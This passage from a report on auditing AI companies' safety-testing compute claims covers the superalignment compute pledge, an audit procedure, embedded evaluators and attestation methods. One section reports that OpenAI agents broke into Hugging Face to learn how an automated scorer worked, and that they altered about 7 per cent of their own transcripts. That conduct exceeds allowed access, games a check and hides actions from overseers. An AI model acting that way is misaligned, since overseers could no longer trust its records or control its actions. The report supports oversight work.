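OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got its computing through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond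 to Kahn's request for comment.

In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew didn't specify whether this was a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of what it had later. The hardware's age also matters because older chips do less work per hour.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or very little until the fourth. Later accounts often dropped the words "secured to date", which makes the promise sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever own. The table applies these readings to an invented company that has 10,000 chips when it makes the pledge and doubles that number every year, giving it 150,000 chip-years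 over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years due in the first year | Chip-years due over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the fleet as it grows | 2,000 | 30,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips each year | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original chips each year | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 100 | 2,000 | 1.3% |

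Depending on how the pledge is read, the amount due over four years varies by a factor of 15, and the amount due in the first year by a factor of 20. On the last reading, the company could give the team almost nothing in its first year and still be on schedule. OpenAI has until July 2027 and could fulfil the pledge mostly at the end, so the pledge was nearly impossible to test while the team existed.

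It was also unclear who should get the computing. After the 2024 reports, five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter that the Office of Senator Schatz published, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what the actual percentage was. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, but it did not report how much computing it had used. It said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

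The 2023 announcement partly supports that reply. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. The new team's shortage of computing therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, although if OpenAI kept refusing the main team's requests, it is hard to see which other teams were using the computing meant for superintelligence research.

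The announcement gives less support to counting all safety work, because OpenAI described the new effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse. A search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 wouldn't count towards the 20 per cent under that wording, though it might under the broader wording of the 2024 reply.

Another 20 per cent figure could add to the confusion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing its new monitoring needs. That figure covers monitoring models as they run, which is different from researching how to control future ones. It is also a percentage of a different base. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing a job needs, it accounts for a sixth of that job's new total, and this applies only to the jobs OpenAI monitors.

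Outsiders learned about the team's budget only because insiders talked. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise it. OpenAI told the senators that it would no longer enforce those agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. That commitment may do more to help outsiders check future claims about safety effort than restating the 20 per cent pledge did.

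### Counting safety staff from public traces

More public information exists about AI companies' staff than about their computing. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people worked full time on safety, but the companies declined to give numbers. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai then estimated them for the column, which Mint republished in March 2026.

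Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 safety staff among an estimated 11,000 or more employees, or about 3.4 per cent. Its broad definition of safety staff included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who aren't normally employees. This could have made the count too high, but the search could also have missed people without detailed public profiles.

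OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 people substantially undercounted its staff. xAI didn't respond.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an engineer may spend half the week on safety without having it in their job title. But only the companies could correct the estimate, and they chose not to. If Glass.ai found just a third of the people who should count, the true share would still be only about 10 per cent.

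A headcount is also a poor measure of testing effort. One engineer can start an automated search that uses hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and a large safety team may do little testing. The columnist mentions that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and presents this as a small humanitarian project that attracted a lot of publicity. The example also shows how much a small team can achieve.

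### Publishing a figure that nobody can check

When a company volunteers a figure, people have something specific to question. The senators could ask about the 20 per cent because OpenAI had promised it, and former employees could say that the team hadn't received it. A company that publishes nothing avoids this kind of scrutiny and gives its competitors no reason to publish anything either.

Readers may reward the company that reports the most hours. A company can raise its total by counting the attacker's training, choosing a favourable conversion or running its tests inefficiently, and none of these makes the model safer. A careful definition can also make a company look worse. OpenAI's Astra figure is a narrower count, so it looks like a large drop from the vaguer GPT-5.6 total. If customers or regulators rank companies by hours, the next developer will have a good reason to include as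 much as possible in its total without explaining how it was counted.

There is also reason to be cautious about unsupported statements in general. The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to safety practice because the companies' public messaging did not match their conduct.

Even so, publishing a figure is better than publishing none, if readers don't use it to rank companies. A figure is most useful when someone with access to the logs could determine whether it is true. The 20 per cent pledge didn't meet this standard, because even the team it was supposed to fund didn't know how to calculate it. The 700,000 hours come closer to meeting it, since OpenAI says what the search was for, but an employee would still need to know which models' computing to count and how to convert it. The on-site assessors in OpenAI's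 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, would need the same definitions before they could check such a total against the company's records.

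## Verifying the claim with access to company records

An auditor with access to a company's records can establish how many GPU-hours the company used, on which model and for what purpose. Financial auditors do something similar when they trace a sample of reported sales back to invoices. The procedure below uses the invented campaign from earlier, in which a company used 300,000 A100e hours to search for jailbreaks, including 240,000 before it fixed a serious jailbreak. Suppose the company's system card claims "300,000 A100e hours of automated jailbreak testing".

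### Seven steps

1. Fix the wording of the claim. The auditor and the company write down the accounting boundary and the conversion to A100e hours. The company then can't redefine the figure when the auditor finds a problem. Agreeing on a definition doesn't show that the number is right.

2. Obtain the logs. The job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records how many chips each job held and for how long. Billing records show which team the company charged, and inference logs show which model ran and how many tokens it processed. Separate systems usually write these records, so an invented job should appear in one and be missing from another. The auditor should extract the data directly or watch someone do it, because a spreadsheet prepared for the audit could contain anything. This step exposes a figure with no records behind it, but not work on a cluster the company never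 mentions.

3. Reconcile the logs with the total. Suppose the scheduler shows 94,600 H100-hours, which is about 300,000 A100e hours by 16-bit arithmetic speed. Billing shows only 88,000, or about 279,000 A100e hours, because the company doesn't charge its teams for jobs that crash. A crashed job still occupied its chips, so the larger total is defensible if the company says what it includes. Reconciliation catches double counting and wrong conversion rates. It doesn't catch a real job with a false label.

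4. Confirm the model version and safeguards for each job. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes, so the auditor can compare the hash of the model in each job with that of the released model. In the invented campaign, the dates and safeguard settings would also reveal which hours came before the fix. The hash alone isn't enough, since SecureBio got very different results from versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared a checkpoint. This step can miss a safeguard that an engineer switched off by hand without recording it.

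5. Read a sample of transcripts to see whether the jobs were tests. This catches customer traffic, debugging or ordinary training that someone filed under safety. It doesn't catch feeble testing, because a weak attack is still an attack.

6. Rerun a sample of the jobs. The auditor compares success rates rather than exact answers, which vary from run to run. If 5 per cent of 1,000 attacks originally succeeded, a faithful rerun should usually give between about 3 and 7 per cent. Rerunning catches invented transcripts and jobs that took far longer on paper than the work requires. It repeats any fault in the grader or the test environment. Rerunning 1 per cent of the campaign would cost about $2,500 at the rental price used earlier.

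7. Review failures the company didn't report. The auditor compares every search, including abandoned ones, with the published account and interviews the people who ran them. This catches a company that ran five searches and described only the clean one. It misses failures that nobody recorded and tests that the company decided not to run.

### Tracing 300 hours to their jobs

Reading every transcript would take too long, so the auditor draws 300 of the 300,000 hours at random. One way to do this is to list the jobs with a running total of their A100e hours, pick 300 random numbers between 0 and 300,000, and find the job that each number falls in. The auditor then traces each hour from its scheduler entry to the inference log and the transcripts, and decides whether it belonged in the total.

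If all 300 sampled items were correctly classified, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent (3/300) of the claimed hours, or 3,000, are misclassified. The table shows how often a sample of this size would miss the misclassified hours entirely.

| True share of hours misclassified | Chance that 300 sampled hours include none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
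| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | Less than 0.0001% |

A single misclassified hour in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The limit hardly depends on the total number of hours. A sample of 300 with no misclassified hours from OpenAI's 700,000 would give the same 1 per cent limit, although 1 per cent would then be 7,000 hours.

The auditor samples hours rather than jobs because jobs vary greatly in size. Suppose the campaign had 10,000 jobs and the 20 largest used half the hours. A random sample of 300 jobs would have a 54 per cent chance of missing all 20. In a random sample of 300 hours, about 150 would come from those 20 jobs.

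The 1 per cent limit holds only if the auditor recognises every misclassified hour they see. An auditor who misses half of them can claim only a 2 per cent limit. Both limits also depend on the job list being genuine, which the earlier checks are meant to establish.

By sampling from the claimed total, an auditor can find hours that shouldn't have been counted, but not testing that the company left out. Sampling from everything the company ran would be an inefficient way to find omitted testing. A cluster of 100,000 A100s supplies 72 million hours in a month, so a search that used 700,000 hours would account for only about three hours in a random sample of 300. The auditor would do better to list every job that loaded the target model and ask about any that are missing from the total.

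### Why a correct total can describe poor testing

The auditor checked only whether each of the 300 sampled hours was spent on jailbreak testing, so the claim would pass even if all of them went to rewordings of a single jailbreak. A company with a skilful attacker using varied jailbreaks would get the same result from this check.

The auditor can also use the transcripts to check whether the testing was narrow. If all 300 sampled hours used the same method, then at 95 per cent confidence that method took up at least 99 per cent of the campaign. A varied sample shows that the attackers tried many methods, but not that they tried the ones that matter. To judge that, the auditor would need the company's list of distinct failures, a discovery curve and preferably a fresh attack by someone else. This work takes experienced red-teamers, unlike much of the reconciliation, which is bookkeeping.

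An auditor's statement should therefore separate the finding about the number of compute-hours from the finding about the quality of the testing. A careless reader could easily take "The records support the total to within 1 per cent" as approval of the testing, although it concerns only quantity.

### Assurance levels

An audit establishes less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The last column below applies each level's description to an effort claim.

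| Level | What the auditor can rely on | What the auditor could say about an hours figure |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | The job list the company supplied adds up to the total |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a view of the whole organisation | Logs, transcripts and interviews support the total |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, but not yet feasible | Independent evidence also supports the logs |
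| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception, but not yet feasible | The company did not forge the logs or hide relevant work |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want auditors to have more access as the scope of the audit and the level of assurance increase, including access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Compute allocation is the essential item for checking an hours figure.

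The seven steps would put the claim at roughly AAL-2. The auditor checks the company's records against each other and repeats some of the work, but still depends on the company's systems for the complete list of jobs. A system card claim that nobody outside the company has checked doesn't reach any of the levels.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. If an audit finds that the hours a company used last spring tested its current product, that finding expires as soon as the company changes the model or its safeguards, even though the number of hours stays the same.

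### What agent records showed at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

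The second took place after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which nobody could have discovered by testing the released product.

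OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit by the investigators. It invited them back to resolve questions about how it had built the datasets, and again to provide a more complete set of transcripts after they noted gaps. Even then, the datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

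METR also found that the agents had researched how to alter the record of their own actions, and had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. One technique made it look as though an agent had run a different command. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale, and agents in an ordinary jailbreak search may never attempt it. An auditor who relies on transcripts should still compare them with scheduler and network logs that the model under test can't write to.

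### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. Charnock and colleagues think such evaluators should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company should let them see anything they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should have to tell them that reason.

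The paper focuses on risks from companies' internal use of AI and says that embedded assessments should extend to other areas later. An audit of testing hours would be a modest extension, since assessors can use the same scheduler and inference logs to see what an internal agent did and how much compute a jailbreak search used. Unannounced assessments, which the paper considers as an option, would be especially useful because the company would have no time to change its job labels beforehand.

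Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company cites compute information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents outside evaluators as a way to check such material without releasing it. That would work well for a claim about compute-hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

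Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture could block one cross-check, because auditors need the model's active parameter count to calculate how much computing a given number of tokens should have required. Timing a few reruns would mostly solve this problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is good evidence that an outsider with access to private records can publicly disagree with a company's published account. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR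 concluded after about 11 weeks of analysis that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the new embedded programme.

OpenAI announced its own pilots on November 16. They differ a good deal in depth:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the systems that control them.
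- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample the model at different stages of training and read the monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review selected alignment evaluations. It will see many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

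None of these assignments, as announced, is to check how much computing OpenAI used for safety testing. Transluce's comes closest because it involves reading transcripts of past evaluation runs, which is part of the procedure above. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, and that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce will at least publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

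Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

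In an audit of testing hours, the lack of messages and interviews would most hinder the search for unreported failures. A scheduler log can show that someone stopped a job after two days, but the auditor would probably need a colleague or a message thread to learn that the job had found a jailbreak the team didn't want to count.

### Technical proof that a test ran

Embedded evaluators still have to trust the company's logs to some extent. Researchers are developing ways to prove that a particular test ran on a particular model. These methods could eventually support the two highest assurance levels.

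One approach uses trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program and the model it has loaded, then signs a record containing the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

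*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the auditor supplies an encrypted set of test questions. The enclave runs the test without showing the model's parameters to the auditor or the questions to the developer, then signs the result together with the hashes. The paper's prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a family of models that anyone can download.

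Protecting a computation can add little computing time. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed most typical queries by less than 7 per cent on models of up to 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, the slowdown was close to zero. At 7 per cent, protecting all of a 700,000-hour search would add 49,000 hours. But these measurements cover a model running on one chip. A frontier model runs on many chips, and a jailbreak search also involves attackers, graders, classifiers and outside tools, all of which would need to run in protected environments or communicate through recorded connections.

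A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company publishes a commitment to the model, which hides the parameters but prevents the company from changing them later unnoticed. It then produces a short mathematical proof that this model gives a certain output for a certain input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the parameters. Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model that normally takes a moment.

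Proving every attempt in a large search would be impractical at that speed. Even if one proof covered a whole attempt, 39 million proofs could take nearly 10 million computing hours, about 14 times the GPT-5.6 total. Proving a random sample of 300 attempts would take at most 75 hours. The company would have to commit to all its transcripts before learning which ones the auditor had chosen. Otherwise, it could prepare good records for only those. Frontier models may also be much larger than 13 billion parameters, which would make each proof take longer.

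Compute-use verification checks what a company's chips were doing, rather than whether one answer is genuine. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, while the developer keeps a detailed record of the model's training. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. This method is only partly useful for verifying testing, because a test leaves the model unchanged. A snapshot would confirm that the chip held the target model at the time, but not whether the model was being tested or answering a customer.

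All of these methods leave parts of an hours claim unverified. A proof that an answer is genuine doesn't show how long the chips took to produce it, so a company could attach a valid proof to an inflated number of hours. A company could also publish proofs only for its clean searches. In their earlier paper on access for evaluators, Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. They add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

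### Selection, payment and silence

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to report that a client's number is wrong. For now, the companies choose their auditors, and some also choose the individuals on the audit team. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, on grounds such as security and conflicts of interest. That may be reasonable for people who handle secret models, but a company could use the same power to keep out someone it expects to be difficult.

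Payment arrangements for evaluators vary. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a harsh report could put its other income from Anthropic at risk.

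METR and Transluce don't take fees from the companies for their assessments, but they do accept free computing. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Auditors who refuse fees still need the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor checking testing hours would face the same pressure, since any company can stop publishing the figure.

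Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between audit roles and the industry. They also recommend alternatives to payment by the audited company and a body to oversee the auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from its proposals, although the proposed conflict-of-interest rules would also constrain them.

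A company's power to redact is harder to remove, because auditors see real secrets. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had happened. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

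OpenAI's terms for interviews are stricter in one respect, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

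These restrictions need not prevent an auditor from confirming an hours figure, because the company has already published the total and confirming it reveals nothing new. But if the records showed 300,000 hours where the company had claimed 700,000, the company could withhold the true number as commercially sensitive. The auditor would then need the right to say that the published figure is wrong without giving the correct one. An auditor with METR's terms at Anthropic could at least challenge such a redaction publicly. An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest access tier would need the company's approval to publish anything.

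## Writing an effort statement that others can check

An auditor can check an hours figure more easily if the company defined it before publishing it. Companies can mostly choose their own definition, because the rules on advanced AI focus on how companies manage risk rather than how they count their testing.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and gives companies with the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and report their measures to the European AI Office. They also run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of computing. An opening principle is that risk assessment deserves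 "significant investment of time and resources", but the principle sets no amount.

Two provisions in the code's appendix deal more directly with effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the first, which requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match what likely misusers could do, for example by adjusting how much computing the model uses while it answers. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers the second, which requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Neither provision defines a unit for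 the total computing used in testing.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a binding law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can do this in a system card. The summaries don't have to state the amount of testing.

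The 10²⁶ threshold counts only training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI trains a model on attacks written by GPT-Red, that training counts, but a search for jailbreaks in the finished model doesn't.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It isn't clear whether this covers OpenAI's figure of 700,000 hours, because OpenAI reports results from its search only for cybersecurity. The act counts expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons as a catastrophic risk if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It counts a cyberattack on that scale only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A jailbroken model that works through hundreds of tool calls by itself might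 qualify, but one that a person directs at every step might not.

Breaking the act can lead to a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general enforces, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the fine at up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework. If the same limit applied to a false hours figure, the maximum fine would be about the cost of renting the chips for the GPT-5.6 search, which was $585,000 to $1.13 million on the earlier estimates.

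A vague figure is also harder to prove false than a precise one. A company that claims "over 700,000 A100e hours" without giving a conversion could defend many different totals, but anyone with access to its logs could disprove a carefully defined claim if it were false. Companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 per cent. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

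Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention duty covers only what the company redacted, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the logs behind a testing total. The act's whistleblower protections may be more useful. A developer can't stop certain employees from telling the attorney general about a suspected violation, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

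In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. It has also signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it agreed there to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor could then check a testing total, but agreeing to assessments does not commit OpenAI to publishing one. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, but that complaint is about the behaviour of the company's systems rather than its claims about testing effort.

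### What reporting standards ask for

Researchers have proposed more detailed standards than these laws contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are.

Several items on the checklist concern effort. A report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the elicitation methods and the number of evaluation runs. It should also state how long the company had to interpret the results before release, which would have helped settle the 2025 dispute about rushed testing. Finally, it should state what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company wrote this down before testing.

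The checklist has no item for total compute. McCaslin and colleagues mention two proposals that come closer. Audit Cards would report limits on resources such as computing infrastructure, and the other proposal would have evaluators specify their compute budgets. STREAM also doesn't cover red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it from chemistry and biology to subjects such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

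*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, collects published results automatically instead of asking companies to complete another form. The settings in its reproducibility check, such as the maximum number of tokens, describe a single attempt rather than a whole campaign. An effort statement would also need to include decisions made during testing, such as adding a safeguard halfway through, but the system leaves those to separate records.

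Published evaluations have scored badly. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation that the system checks for. For 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. Outsiders can at least rerun many benchmarks, which they can't do with a company's private jailbreak search.

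### A template

The template below combines the useful parts of these standards with the information that readers need to interpret a testing total.

| Field | What the company states | Reason for asking | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Activity, amount and unit | Readers need to know what the number measures | Public |
| Boundary | Models and training included | One campaign can produce several totals | Public |
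| Version | Model snapshot and active safeguards | Results may not apply to a different version | Public; file hashes for the auditor |
| Dates | Start, end and date of each major fix | Hours before a fix didn't test the fixed system | Public |
| Hardware and conversion | Chips, hours on each, conversion rate, and whether metered or estimated | New chips can change a converted total | Public; utilisation for the auditor |
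| Tokens and attempts | Number of each and typical length of an attempt | Attackers' budgets are easier to compare with attempts than with hours | Public |
| Kinds of attack | Methods, languages, tools and risk domains | Many attempts may repeat one idea | Public in outline; shares by domain for the auditor |
| Discovery curve | Distinct failures against attempts, with a rule for "distinct" | It shows whether the search was still finding new failures | Public |
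| Failures found and fixed | Number, severity and any left unfixed | Effort means little without results | Totals public; working jailbreaks for the auditor |
| Retests after the fix | Replays and new searches, listed separately | Replaying an attack tests only the known failure | Public |
| Tester access | Internal information available to attackers | Extra information can shorten a search | Public |
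| Records kept | Types of log and how long the company keeps them | An auditor can't check deleted logs | List public; logs for the auditor |
| Who checked | Auditor, work done, payment and refused requests | Readers can judge the auditor's independence | Public |

Most of these fields can be public. The main exceptions, for the reasons given earlier, are working jailbreaks, detailed gaps in coverage and the utilisation figure. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the company's report. For example, a government institute could confirm that the company had searched all its risk domains, without revealing which got the fewest hours.

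A company should also mark each empty field as "withheld" or "not measured". Otherwise readers can't distinguish a company that is protecting its attempt count from one that never counted attempts. California's rule on describing and justifying redactions would be a sensible model for withheld fields.

Companies need to plan the records before testing starts. In its September 2026 guidelines for training, OpenAI recommends keeping AI agents' transcripts in storage that prevents later changes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives write-once storage accounts as an example. The same storage would suit jailbreak tests, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered their own transcripts. However, this storage wouldn't show that a record was correct when the system wrote it.

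### The GPT-5.6 figure in the template

The next table fills in the template with information from OpenAI's July 2026 system card. It splits some fields into parts. A blank cell means the card doesn't give that information for the automated search.

| Field | Stated in the GPT-5.6 card |
|---|---|
| Claim: amount and unit | Over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours |
| Claim: activity | Searching for universal jailbreaks |
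| Boundary: models and training included | |
| Version: model snapshot | |
| Version: active safeguards | Model and safeguards attacked together |
| Dates: start, end and fixes | |
| Hardware: chips used | |
| Hardware: conversion to A100e | |
| Hardware: metered or estimated | |
| Tokens | |
| Attempts | |
| Kinds of attack: search methods | Optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and test-time search |
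| Kinds of attack: share of effort by method and domain | |
| Discovery curve | |
| Failures: number found | |
| Failures: most serious | Best jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of CyberGym tasks |
| Retests: known attack | 0% success after the fixes |
| Retests: new search of the fixed system | |
| Tester access: what the automated attackers could see | |
| Records kept | |
| Who checked the figure | |

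Only six of the 21 entries have an answer. That count depends on how finely the template divides the fields, and a reader can partly fill some of the gaps from other documents. The preview card, for instance, shows that OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours by June 26. But the July card doesn't give enough information to convert the hours into attempts or to work out how many of the hours were spent testing the released system.

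The card is more forthcoming about human testing. For example, it says that the private firms used a custom connection that mirrored the product.

OpenAI could fill in more of the table without revealing much sensitive information. Its GPT-6 Astra card gives three of the missing details for its own figure: whether the hours were metered or estimated, which models' compute they include, and what the internal testers could see.

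A clear statement doesn't have to be long either. The company in the invented campaign could write:

> Between March 2 and April 24, the company used 94,600 H100-hours to search its new model and safeguards for universal jailbreaks. This is about 300,000 A100e hours, counting each H100-hour as 3.17 A100e hours based on 16-bit arithmetic speed. The total comes from scheduler logs and covers the target, attacker and grader, but excludes a further 300,000 A100e hours spent training the attacker. The search found one universal jailbreak in the first 240,000 A100e hours, and the company fixed it on April 13. In the remaining 60,000 A100e hours, a new search made 1.1 million attempts of about 10,000 tokens each and found none.

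This paragraph shows that only a fifth of the hours tested the fixed system. The kinds of attack, the discovery curve and the auditor's findings would need a second paragraph or a short table.

### When the number becomes a target

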